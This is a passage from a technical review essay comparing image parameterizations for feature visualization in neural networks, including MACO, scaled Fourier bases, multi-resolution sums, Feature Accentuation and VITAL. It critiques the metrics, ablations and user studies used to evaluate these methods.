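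Whether the magnitudes stay fixed depends on how a program keeps pixel values in range. Multiplying every picture by the same constant keeps them fixed. Rescaling each picture by its own minimum and maximum preserves the balance between coarse and fine waves but lets the overall contrast vary. Clipping the values or passing them through a sigmoid changes the magnitudes and can add fine waves, as the sigmoid does in the Fourier recipe. The optimizer could exploit this to some extent. The constraint would then hold exactly before this step but only approximately for the image the network receives. Computing the Fourier magnitudes of a finished picture would show how much they have changed.

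### Transparency from the gradients

An optimized picture often contains repeated patterns and filler, and fixed magnitudes make filler hard to avoid. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* dealt with this by optimizing an opacity for every pixel, which required random backgrounds and a change to the objective. MACO gets a transparency map from numbers it has already computed. Backpropagation has to find the gradient for each pixel on its way to the phases, so the program can simply add up the absolute values over the run:

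$$\alpha = \sum_n \left|\frac{\partial a(x_n)}{\partial x_n}\right|,$$

where $x_n$ is the image at step $n$. Areas with a large total stay visible and the others fade. Fel and colleagues compare the map to SmoothGrad, a method that explains a classifier's answer by averaging its gradients over noisy copies of an image.

The map differs in meaning from an optimized opacity. A gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which can be small for a pixel that is essential but already has a good value. The sum also includes gradients from the early steps, when the picture looked quite different. Since the map has no influence on the optimization, fading an area doesn't test whether the unit can do without it. One could test this by placing the masked picture on new backgrounds and measuring the score again.

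### Scores on three networks

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and with optimization in the pixel basis. They used two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT (which accepts patches of different sizes), and the convolutional network ResNetV2. For each network and method, they generated 500 images, each maximizing the score of one ImageNet class, and calculated three measures.

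The plausibility score is the distance between a picture and photographs of the same class, measured in a network's intermediate activations. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, using the last layer of the classifier Inception v3. Lower is better for both. Transferability is the percentage of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The table gives the average over the six classifiers tested. The paper does not report transferability for the pixel basis.

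| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability (%) | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| | Fourier | 40 | 40 | 38 |

MACO came first in every column. Its lead in FID is modest, at 8% over the Fourier recipe on FlexiViT and less than 2% on ResNetV2. Its lead in transferability is large and holds for each of the six classifiers on each of the three networks. The transferability result is the most useful of the three, because a pattern that works only through the quirks of one network should fail on the others. It doesn't prove that people would recognize the picture, since classifiers trained on the same photographs can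 share quirks.

Which network MACO suits best depends on the measure. ResNetV2 has the highest transferability but the worst FID. This may be partly because FID measures resemblance to photographs in general, including their backgrounds, while a classifier can recognize a class from a few distinctive parts. Fel and colleagues accept that no single measure is sufficient and argue that the three are more informative together.

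The FID comparison may also favour MACO slightly, because it used only the central 299 × 299 pixels of each 512 × 512 picture. According to *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin et al., 2024), the original MACO crops fell more often near the centre, so that area received more of the optimization.

A larger difficulty is that the methods differed in more than the variables they optimized. MACO used crops and noise, while the Fourier and pixel methods used ten transformations from Lucid. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the variables, and some of MACO's improvement could come from the crops.

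### Without the crops and the noise

The paper's ablation on FlexiViT removed the parts of MACO one after another, which gives some idea of how much each part contributes. The last column is the class score that the optimization was meant to maximize.

| Method | Plausibility distance | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with transparency | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
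| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with its transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

(The plausibility distances are on a different scale from those in the main comparison. The paper also prints the changes in FID for the crops and the noise with the wrong sign, as if removing them had improved it.)

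When neither method uses transformations, MACO is 4% better than the Fourier recipe in plausibility and 4% worse in FID. The crops alone change FID by 91, far more than the gap between the two complete methods. So the table gives little evidence that fixing the magnitudes makes pictures more natural by itself. Fel and colleagues conclude that the Fourier recipe benefits less from transformations than MACO does, but each method had its own transformations, so the difference could come from those rather than from the variables being optimized.

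The missing experiment is to run the Fourier recipe with MACO's crops and noise. This would now be easy, because the Fourier and MACO functions in Serre Lab's library have the same default crops, noise, learning rate and number of steps. The library's Fourier function has a default decay power of 1.5, steeper than Lucid's 1, which should hold back fine detail for longer.

Without transformations, MACO reached a class score of 11.7 and the Fourier recipe 12.4, so fixing every magnitude lowered the score by only about 6%. Phases alone are evidently enough to excite a class unit strongly. But the pictures with these high scores were the least plausible of their kind. Optimization can therefore find patterns that excite a network but mean little to people, even when every wave has its natural magnitude.

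Fel and colleagues describe a trade-off between the class score and plausibility. Each time they removed a transformation, the score rose and the pictures became less natural. They also conclude that the transparency map doesn't significantly affect any of the measures, though in this table it improves the plausibility distance by 46, compared with 27 for the noise.

### A test with 174 people

Fel and colleagues tested more directly whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 whose answers were significantly worse than guessing. Each of the remaining 174 saw only one kind of picture (Fourier, MACO with the transparency map, or MACO without it) or no pictures at all.

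In each trial, a participant saw four visualizations of a class unit and two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most. In the other, it covered a different object or another part of the same object. The participant had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. Each participant completed 57 trials, drawn from 19 classes (including peacock, broccoli and obelisk) in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT.

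In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers put the second square wherever it left the activation highest, which was often on the background. People who saw no visualizations chose correctly 83% of the time, presumably because it was obvious which copy still showed the main object.

In the main study, both versions of MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) compared with no visualization. The increase was 0.92 without the transparency map and 0.69 with it. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 85% of the time without the map and about 82% with it. The difference between the two versions was not significant, so there is no sign that the map helped people with this task.

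The Fourier pictures did not differ significantly from no visualization, but they may still have helped. The reported differences imply that they raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would take someone from 70% to 75%. The study was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. MACO's advantage over the Fourier pictures was significant with and without the map.

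ViT was the hardest of the three networks to predict. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method does not. But when they compared a statistical model that let each method's benefit vary between networks with one that kept it the same for all, the two fitted about equally well, so they chose the simpler one. The study therefore shows that MACO helps across these three networks, but not that its benefit grows with network depth.

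All the units were classes with familiar names. A participant who recognizes the visualization as broccoli can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, so the test may largely measure whether people can guess the class. Showing them the word "broccoli" might have worked as well, but the study had no group that saw only the word. It also had no group that saw photographs that excite the unit, the usual alternative to synthesized pictures. Units in the middle of a network, for which visualization is most needed, have no names to guess.

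Fel and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They write that a realistic picture doesn't necessarily explain a network well, and that their three measures apply only to class units. They also note that a visualization may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, one the network relies on even though it is unrelated to the class. MACO would suppress part of this evidence by design. Their website, Lens, therefore shows MACO pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes next to pieces of real photographs that excite the same direction in ResNet50's activations.

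### Starting from a photograph

A visualization that starts from random noise shows in general what excites a unit, but it may be hard to relate to a particular photograph that excites it. Hamblin and colleagues therefore start the ascent from the photograph and exaggerate whatever the unit responds to. For example, an iguana gradually turns into a turtle when the program maximizes the score of a turtle class.

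Without further restrictions, the program soon covers the photograph with unrelated patterns. Their objective therefore includes a penalty for moving too far from the original photograph $x_0$:

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\big\|,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations of an early layer of the network, $\tau$ is a random transformation that the program applies to both images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

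The penalty measures distance in activations because pixel distances don't capture patterns. Suppose two images are plain grey, in slightly different shades, and a third has stripes that alternate between the two shades. The striped image differs from each plain one at only half the pixels, so it is closer to both of them than they are to each other. A person would see the striped image as the odd one out, and the early layers of the network treat it in much the same way. When the penalty used pixel distances, faint patterns appeared across the whole background.

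Because the method starts from a photograph, MACO could use that photograph's magnitudes, which are better than an average. Hamblin and colleagues tried this in an appendix, keeping the photograph's magnitudes fixed and optimizing only the phases. The changes were meaningful, unlike those in the pixel basis, but the pictures were slightly noisier and had less contrast than those made with the scaled Fourier basis. They concluded that MACO was too restrictive for this purpose, at least on InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), and used the Fourier basis for the rest of the paper.

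Counting variables suggests why. In each colour channel, an image of $N$ pixels has about $N/2$ independent magnitudes, so keeping them all fixed imposes about $N/2$ conditions on any change. A change confined to the iguana's head might involve only $N/10$ pixels, which gives fewer variables than conditions, so in general no such change exists. Any change has to extend into the rest of the picture, where it would look like noise.

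*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether the network processes these pictures as it processes photographs. Hamblin and colleagues correlated the activations for pairs of images at each layer. Ordinary visualizations of a class correlated poorly with photographs of the class in most layers. Pictures that started from photographs correlated better with other photographs of the class, on average, than the photographs did with one another. This is plausible because exaggerating what the members of a class have in common should make a picture more typical. The result depended on $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the pictures moved away from natural activations and became more like ordinary visualizations.

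The exaggeration can mislead if the unit hardly responds to the photograph. When the program maximized the score for "school bus" from a picture of an iguana, it produced parts of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like one in the picture. Hamblin and colleagues therefore hide the areas that contribute little to the unit's activation, using a threshold set from many photographs. Scaling the map of these contributions separately for each photograph would always leave something visible.

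The researchers tested the method on about 300 people, using 50 units from a middle layer of InceptionV1. Each photograph to be explained excited a unit strongly but produced network activations unlike those of the photograph that excited the unit most. Participants chose which of two similar images would also excite the unit. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the most exciting photograph and 58.4% with the method's exaggerated picture. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but the standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over the most exciting photograph is weak evidence. That photograph was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen cases it was unlikely to explain.

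### From a prediction to a description

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO as one step in explaining a single prediction in words. The method finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, uses MACO to make a picture that maximizes the sum of their activations, and then uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, to find the phrases that best match this picture. For a photograph that a classifier labelled as a cat, it produced "whisker spots", whereas an earlier method that matched phrases to the whole photograph produced "cushions".

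The pictures were given back to the classifier to check that they preserved what had led to the prediction. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the pictures to the class it had originally predicted, while ViT did so for only 11%. ViT's figure rose to 99% when the neurons were replaced with units from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses the activations so that only a few units are active at a time. The same replacement lowered the figure from 79% to 48% for a version of ResNet-50 trained without labels.

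All these runs used the same parameterization, so the poor result for ViT came from the choice of units. This is probably because single neurons in a transformer contribute to many unrelated features, as Yamauchi and colleagues argue. Using natural magnitudes can't correct for an objective that mixes several features.

The 99% does not measure how clear the pictures are to people, because each picture was tested on the same classifier it had been optimized for, and an adversarial pattern would pass that test too. Using a second classifier, as in the transferability measure, would have been a stricter test. The paper's main scores for its phrases have a similar weakness, because they measure how well the phrases match the MACO pictures, and the paper's method used those same pictures to choose the phrases.

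## Summing images at many resolutions

MACO keeps fine detail in check by ruling out most images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also wanted natural-looking pictures, but their parameterization rules out nothing. The program keeps 224 versions of a picture, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarges each one to full size and adds them together:

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} U_r\,\theta_r\Big).$$

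Here $\theta_r$ is a grid of colours with $r$ pixels on a side, and the matrix $U_r$ enlarges it by interpolation. The optimizer adjusts all the grids at once. The tanh and the halves around it keep colours between 0 and 1, and together they are equivalent to a logistic sigmoid with its input doubled.

The largest grid is an ordinary pixel image, so it could produce any image by itself. The other 223 grids add variables but no new images. Together the grids have 3,771,600 variables per colour channel, or about 75 for every pixel.

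Whitaker had already released a small library, *ImStack*, that represents an image as a few layers, each twice the size of the one before. Its documentation gives a plain reason for doing this: changing one pixel hardly affects the image, so optimizing pixels is slow and the results are noisy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, then used every size from 1 to 224, in order to make adversarial images whose changes a person could understand. They point out that the optimizer could have used the largest grid alone, but in practice it changed all of them. This is what one would expect from gradient descent, which changes every variable that has a gradient, and the coarse variables have large ones. (Lucid's shared low-resolution grids work in a similar way, but their purpose is to align several frames.)

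### How far each wave moves

The sum inside the tanh is linear, so the earlier result about preconditioning applies, even though there are now more variables than pixels. Placing the enlargement matrices side by side gives $A = [U_1, U_2, \dots, U_{224}]$, and therefore

$$AA^\top = \sum_{r=1}^{224} U_r U_r^\top.$$

In each term, $U_r^\top$ adds up the gradient over all the pixels that a coarse variable affects, about $(224/r)^2$ of them, and $U_r$ spreads the resulting change over the same pixels. When a wave is long compared with the grid spacing, the gradients within each patch agree, and the grid changes the wave $(224/r)^2$ times as much as a pixel image would, but when the wave alternates within a patch, the gradients cancel and the grid barely changes it. At the extreme, the 1 × 1 grid has a gain of 50,176 for a uniform change of brightness and zero for any wave that completes a whole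 number of cycles across the picture.

A grid with $r$ pixels on a side can draw at most $r/2$ cycles along an axis. A wave with $k$ cycles across the picture therefore gets help only from grids with $r \ge 2k$, and its gain is roughly

$$\sum_{r=2k}^{224}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2 \approx 224^2\Big(\frac{1}{2k}-\frac{1}{224}\Big).$$

The first term dominates for all but the finest waves, so the gain falls a little faster than $1/f$. The table compares this gain with the gains and Adam steps of the scaled Fourier basis, with all values relative to those for a wave four pixels long.

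| Wavelength (pixels) | Grids that can draw it | Multi-resolution sum, plain ascent | Scaled Fourier, plain ascent | Scaled Fourier, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 223 | 142 | 3,136 | 56 |
| 56 | 217 | 29 | 196 | 14 |
| 14 | 193 | 6 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 113 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This parameterization favours coarse patterns partly because it can build them at almost every resolution, while it can build the finest pattern only at the highest. The difference in the number of grids accounts for a factor of only two between the top and bottom rows. The rest comes from the coarse variables, each of which changes many pixels at once.

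Waves shorter than four pixels have much lower gains. Their exact gains are hard to give because real interpolation doesn't cut off sharply at $r/2$ cycles, but none can be below 1, since the full-size grid always contributes 1. At the same learning rate, fine detail therefore develops at least as fast as in the pixel basis, and everything else develops faster. Blurring the gradient, by contrast, practically freezes the finest waves. Comparing the sum with pixels at a single learning rate is unfair, because even a four-pixel wave moves over 200 times as far per step with the sum.

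The three colour channels have separate grids with the same gains, so the formula, unlike Lucid's colour matrix, does not favour lightness over hue.

### Every size or every doubling

A close relative of this sum is the BPX preconditioner, named after Bramble, Pasciak and Xu, which numerical analysts use to solve equations on fine grids. *Local Refinement and Multilevel Preconditioning* (Aksoylu, Bond and Holst, 2010) writes it as a sum in which each term is an enlargement matrix times its transpose, with a weight of 1 in two dimensions. *Quantum preconditioning method for finite difference discretizations of the Poisson equation* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats it as a change of variables with more new variables than original unknowns. In computer vision, *Fast surface interpolation using hierarchical basis functions* (Szeliski, 1990) used a pyramid of resolutions to smooth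 the search direction when fitting surfaces.

The discrete Laplacian multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by roughly $f^2$. BPX approximates its inverse, so its gain is about $1/f^2$, the same as for the scaled Fourier basis and steeper than for the sum over all sizes. The two sums differ because their grids are spaced differently. BPX doubles the size each time, so each octave has one grid. In Fort and Whitaker's sum, the octave from 10 to 20 pixels has about ten grids and the octave from 100 to 200 has about a hundred. These extra grids at the fine end halve the slope. Keeping only the doublings to save memory will therefore also slow down the fine detail.

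The optimizer matters just as much, because Adam largely cancels the advantage that coarse variables get from their larger gradients. By a rough calculation for a noise-like gradient, switching from plain gradient ascent to Adam reduces the ratio between the top and bottom rows of the table from 142 to about 7. Adam on a doubling stack would give steps of roughly $1/f$, so the example in *ImStack*'s documentation, which uses this combination, is sensible. Adam on all 224 sizes would lose most of the smoothing.

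### Pictures from CLIP

Fort and Whitaker used plain gradient descent, with 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.2, mainly to make a picture match a caption as measured by CLIP. At each step, they made 32 copies of the picture, shifted each by up to 56 pixels (a quarter of its width), added noise of 0.2 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and combined the gradients from three CLIP models. They did not train a generator.

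The paper's ablation compares three pictures: one from optimizing pixels alone, one that adds the random changes and the ensemble of models, and one from the full method, which looks the most natural. The 2024 paper has a more detailed ablation, using a caption for a photograph of the University of Cambridge. Optimizing pixels alone gave noise. Adding random noise during optimization brought out a hint of structure, random shifts then made the buildings recognizable, and the sum over resolutions made the whole picture clear. Because the parts were added in this order, the pictures don't show what the sum would do without the shifts and the noise.

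Apart from the power spectrum, the only evidence for the method's quality is example pictures, including the evidence that each component helps and that the method extends to tasks such as style transfer. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no theory of why the method works, and they don't know why some CLIP models were unsuitable for it. The gains above explain part of why it works, the preference for coarse structure, but not why two similar CLIP models would behave differently.

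The ensemble is a drawback for feature visualization. An image optimized for three models is more likely to contain something a person can recognize, but it mainly shows what the models have in common. Someone studying a unit in one network also needs to see the features specific to that network.

Before moving to captions, Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried a task closer to ordinary activation maximization. They made pictures of ImageNet classes with seven classifiers, using 50 steps, shifts of up to 5 pixels and much stronger noise (standard deviation 0.6). GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly identified what the pictures showed in all eight cases. They also set a target halfway between two classes and got a picture of a geyser behind trees at a lakeside. Eight pictures is a small test, but it suggests that the approach isn't limited to CLIP.

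### A natural spectrum from random gradients

Fort and Whitaker measured the power spectrum of their pictures and found a slope near −2, as in photographs. They present this as a sign that the method preserves the statistics of natural images, but the same slope could arise without any contribution from CLIP.

Suppose the network's gradient were just independent random numbers, with the same strength at every frequency. The preconditioner would multiply each wave by its gain, which falls roughly as $1/f$, so the power of the resulting image would fall roughly as $1/f^2$. The exact sums give a slope of about −2.3 between wavelengths of 224 and 14 pixels. The image would look like clouds, and its spectrum would be close to that of a photograph.

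An observation in the 2024 paper fits this explanation. In a picture of a nuclear explosion, the values in the grids fell approximately as $1/r$ from the smallest grid to the largest. A coarse variable's gradient is a sum over $(224/r)^2$ pixels. If the pixel gradients in each patch had the same sign, the sum would be proportional to the number of pixels, and the values would fall as $1/r^2$. If they were independent, the sum would grow as the square root of that number, and the values would fall as $1/r$. The observed rate therefore matches a noise-like gradient, although it is approximate and comes from a single picture.

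The slope is thus weak evidence that CLIP's knowledge of natural images shaped the picture. Rerunning the program with random numbers in place of CLIP's gradient would show how much of the slope comes from the parameterization. The recognizable Cambridge buildings, however, must come from CLIP, because random gradients would never produce them.

### Matching pictures to words inside a language model

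*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the internal activations of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts text and images. Its vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one per patch, which a language model then processes alongside the words. Earlier studies had concluded that the activations for an image and for the matching word become similar only in the middle or late layers of the language model.

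To test this for a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers optimized an image so that its activations at a chosen layer pointed in the same direction as the word's:

$$\max_\theta\ \cos\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,(p_i - b_{\text{image}}),\ \ t - b_{\text{text}}\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the activation for patch $i$, and $t$ is the activation for the word. The baseline $b_{\text{image}}$ is the average activation for a plain grey image, and $b_{\text{text}}$ is the average activation for 100 other words. Subtracting them removes what all images or all words have in common. The weights $\alpha_i$ favour patches that already resemble the word and lie near the centre. The researchers then showed the finished image to GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, and asked what it depicted.

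This test depends on the parameterization. When the program optimizes pixels directly, it tends to find patterns that work only on the model it optimizes for. If GPT-5 failed to recognize such an image, that would be no evidence about whether Gemma's activations for words and pictures correspond. Wybitul and colleagues therefore chose Direct Ascent Synthesis to steer the search towards images that other models can recognize.

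Their images were 448 pixels wide and used 23 grids, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 in steps of 20 pixels. The gain formula implies that the 8 × 8 grid provides about 86% of the gain for the coarsest waves, so its 64 colours largely determine the layout. The program ran for 600 steps of gradient descent with momentum, using eight randomly altered copies per step and a learning rate of 0.04 or 0.15, depending on the layer. The shifts of up to 56 pixels are the same as in the original method, but half as large relative to the image. The noise was 0.1, which the paper attributes to the original method, although Fort and Whitaker used 0.2.

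The researchers tested 105 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. When the question named the category ("What animal is in the image?"), GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals from layer 1, as well as about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It failed on famous people and nationalities at every layer. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 did consistently well only on animals, recognizing about 45% in layers 1 and 5.

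The animals are the strongest evidence, because there are many possible answers and the result barely depends on the hint. The seasons are much weaker evidence, because guessing among four would be right 25% of the time, and a green or white tint might be enough to suggest summer or winter. Some images contain the concept's written name instead of a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count these, but they found that many of the successes for objects and cities without a hint were of this kind. Such an image shows that the model connects written words in pictures with words in text, which is different from connecting a picture of a kettle with the word "kettle".

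"Layer one" here is the first layer of the language model, which receives the image only after the whole vision encoder has processed it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the first stage of visual processing contains concepts like "giraffe".

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images GPT-5 recognized would be hard for a person to identify. This doesn't undermine their test, but it makes the method less useful for showing people what a model represents. They compared two ways of averaging the patches but didn't compare parameterizations, so scaled Fourier coefficients with the same shifts and noise might have worked equally well.

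At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply for nearly every category that had done well earlier, and for animals it was close to zero. InternVL 3 8B, another model of this type, showed no such drop when the researchers tested it on animals. A separate check on Gemma, using photographs of apples and oranges, suggests a reason. In these middle layers, the activations for both words were closer to those for white noise than to those for any of the photographs. If noise scores higher than a photograph of an apple, a parameterization that can produce every image can delay the appearance of noise but cannot make the apple the highest-scoring image.

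## How the parameterizations compare

Some parameterizations only delay noise, while others make some of it impossible. The table compares the seven cases. The "Yes" entries in its second column don't account for pure black and pure white, which a sigmoid or tanh approaches but never reaches.

| Parameterization | Can it produce every image? | Is the map linear? | Natural-image statistic | Number of variables | How noise can still enter |
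|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gradients | Yes, but a heavy blur nearly freezes the finest waves | Yes for a blur, no for Mordvintsev's pyramid | None for a blur; the pyramid gives every octave equal strength, as in photographs | One per colour value | A steady gradient builds it up slowly |
| Scaled Fourier coefficients | Yes | Yes, before the sigmoid | Magnitudes fall as $1/f$ | About one per colour value | Fine waves keep growing in long runs |
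| Decorrelated colour | Yes | Yes, before the sigmoid | Covariance of red, green and blue | One per colour value | Grey speckle, because the matrix affects only colour |
| Small drawing networks (CPPNs) | No | No | None | 8,451 in Lucid, for any picture size | Deep networks can draw very fine stripes |
| Shared, transparent and textured images | Yes for flat pictures, no for views of a solid object | Yes for shared frames (before the sigmoid) and textures, no for opacity | None | More than one per colour value for shared frames; four per pixel with opacity | Through the full-resolution part or the texture |
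| Phase-only optimization (MACO) | No | No | Average magnitude of every wave | About one for every two colour values | Fine waves of natural strength can form meaningless patterns |
| Sum over many resolutions | Yes | Yes, before the tanh | None, though the gains fall roughly as $1/f$ | About 75 per colour value | The largest grid changes as fast as pixels do |

### Slower noise or fewer images

Parameterizations differ mainly in whether they reweight the optimizer's steps or exclude some images altogether. Smoothed gradients, scaled Fourier coefficients, decorrelated colour, shared frames and the multi-resolution sum only reweight steps. If a noisy image scores higher than every clean one, it will still do so under any of these parameterizations, so the result depends on how many steps the optimizer takes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* suggests that Fourier variables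 may also alter the basins of attraction, but it is unclear whether reweighting changes where a run ends or only how fast it gets there.

CPPNs and MACO cannot produce some images. This restriction makes longer runs less harmful, but it also makes it harder to interpret what is missing from a picture. If a MACO picture has no regular stripes, the unit may not respond to stripes, or the fixed Fourier magnitudes may have ruled them out.

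The patterns a parameterization favours matter more than how many variables it has. The multi-resolution sum has 75 times as many variables as the pixel basis, yet its pictures are smoother. Bladon and Bent attribute their clearer low-resolution, greyscale pictures to having fewer variables, but their small Fourier grid probably helped because it left out the coefficients of the finest waves.

### MACO and Fourier with the same crops

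*VITAL*, by Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, has the broadest comparison by people who designed neither the Fourier recipe nor MACO. The paper also introduces a competing method, so it is worth checking how they ran the others.

The paper's own method adjusts an image until its channels have a similar mix of strong and weak activations to photographs of a class, rather than maximizing an activation. It takes 50 photographs of the class and records how strongly each channel responds to them in several layers. To compare the image with the photographs, it sorts both sets of activations and pairs the values by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the image, and the photographs' sorted averages are 2, 1 and 0. The 5 then has a target of 2, the 3 a target of 1 and the 1 a target of 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, about 4.7. It depends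 on how many strong activations there are, but not on where they are. The paper describes adjusting the image itself with small random shifts, and mentions no Fourier basis for this method.

The comparison also includes DeepInversion, which raises a class score while keeping the statistics of the activations realistic across a batch of images.

For the Fourier baseline, Görgün and colleagues kept MACO's settings, including its crops and noise, and removed only the fixed magnitudes. The MACO paper lacked this comparison because each method there had its own transformations. Görgün and colleagues made three pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of pictures that the network under study assigns to the intended class. A lower FID is better. The CLIP score is the percentage of pictures that CLIP matches to the right class name, which is between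 65% and 71% for real photographs.

| Network | Measure | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Accuracy (%) | 21.3 | 29.4 | 100 | 99.9 |
| | FID | 422 | 361 | 36 | 59 |
| | CLIP (%) | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | Accuracy (%) | 15.5 | 9.2 | 100 | 99.9 |
| | FID | 410 | 419 | 93 | 79 |
| | CLIP (%) | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | Accuracy (%) | 60.1 | 66.1 | – | 99.97 |
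| | FID | 454 | 370 | – | 89 |
| | CLIP (%) | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | Accuracy (%) | 25.3 | 44.3 | – | 99.8 |
| | FID | 448 | 372 | – | 128 |
| | CLIP (%) | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | Accuracy (%) | 17.0 | 24.9 | – | 89.6 |
| | FID | 332 | 281 | – | 174 |
| | CLIP (%) | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 |

(These FID scores all use ResNet50's features, so one can compare them across networks. The paper's main table claims to use ResNet50's features too, but its numbers match an appendix column that uses each network's own.)

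Fixing the magnitudes seems to help. CLIP recognized MACO pictures between 1.7 and 2.6 times as often as Fourier pictures on all five networks, and MACO had the higher accuracy on four of them. The FID result is less clear, because MACO had the better score on four networks with ResNet50's features but on only two with each network's own features. The shared settings may also have put the Fourier baseline at a disadvantage. A learning rate of 1.0 suits phases, which are periodic, but it is 20 times the rate Lucid uses for Fourier coefficients. If the code scales its coefficients as Lucid does, the colours could reach their limits within a few steps.

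Both methods have poor absolute scores. Yamauchi and colleagues write that MACO keeps a picture within the distribution of natural images, which is hard to reconcile with FID scores of 281 to 419.

Some scores are low enough to raise doubts about the test. ResNet50 assigned only 29% of MACO pictures to the class they were optimized for. In the MACO paper, *other* classifiers recognized 64% to 91% of the pictures, depending on which network the pictures came from. The crops may explain part of this difference. If the average crop is a quarter as wide as the picture, the network mostly receives small pieces during optimization but classifies the whole picture in the test, where objects appear at about a quarter of the size they were optimized for.

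The results for inner neurons are also odd. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations for synthesized pictures with those for the 50 photographs that most excite each neuron. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen picture excites the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph. It was 0.31 for Fourier, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL. The Fourier and MACO pictures were made to maximize a neuron's activation, yet they usually excited it less than its best photographs did. Either these runs didn't get far, or the test conditions differed too much from those of the optimization.

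### What the photographs contribute to VITAL

VITAL's pictures are easier to recognize, but part of the reason is that the method copies from photographs. When it visualizes a class, its loss doesn't include the class score, so the picture shows how the network represents photographs of that class, including parts that may not affect the score. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images of other classes to the reference set, the CLIP score on ResNet50 fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The network was the same, so the difference came from the references. As with a trained generator, it is hard to tell how much of the picture's realism comes from the network.

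FID also favours VITAL, because FID compares activations with those of photographs, which is close to what VITAL optimizes. The CLIP score is more independent of that objective. DeepInversion scores well on both metrics when it optimizes 64 pictures together, but when it optimizes one at a time, its CLIP score on ResNet50 drops from 29.9% to 4.7%.

In the first user study, 58 participants rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched the photo crops that most excite those neurons, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task favoured VITAL because it optimizes pictures to resemble such crops. The third task provides the strongest evidence because participants had no hint of the class. A language model measured the similarity between each description and the true class name, and VITAL's median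 similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other method's.

The second study, with 42 people, repeated the MACO paper's task of choosing between two partly covered copies of a photograph. For four class units, people chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion pictures, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with Fourier. For nine inner neurons, the figures were 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier. These percentages fit 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner neurons. MACO therefore led Fourier by one answer on the classes and two on the inner neurons, which is no evidence of a difference. No group did the task without the generated pictures, so the study can't show how much any of the methods helped.

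### Repeated patterns and the objective

Fourier and MACO pictures often repeat the same eye or patch of fur many times. *VITAL* attributes this to maximizing activation. If that is right, a better parameterization won't remove the repetition.

There is a good argument for this in networks such as ResNet50, which average the last layer's features over all positions before computing the class scores. Let $f_p$ be the features at position $p$, $P$ the number of positions, $w$ the class's weights and $b$ a constant. The class score is

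$$s = b + \frac1P\sum_p w\cdot f_p,$$

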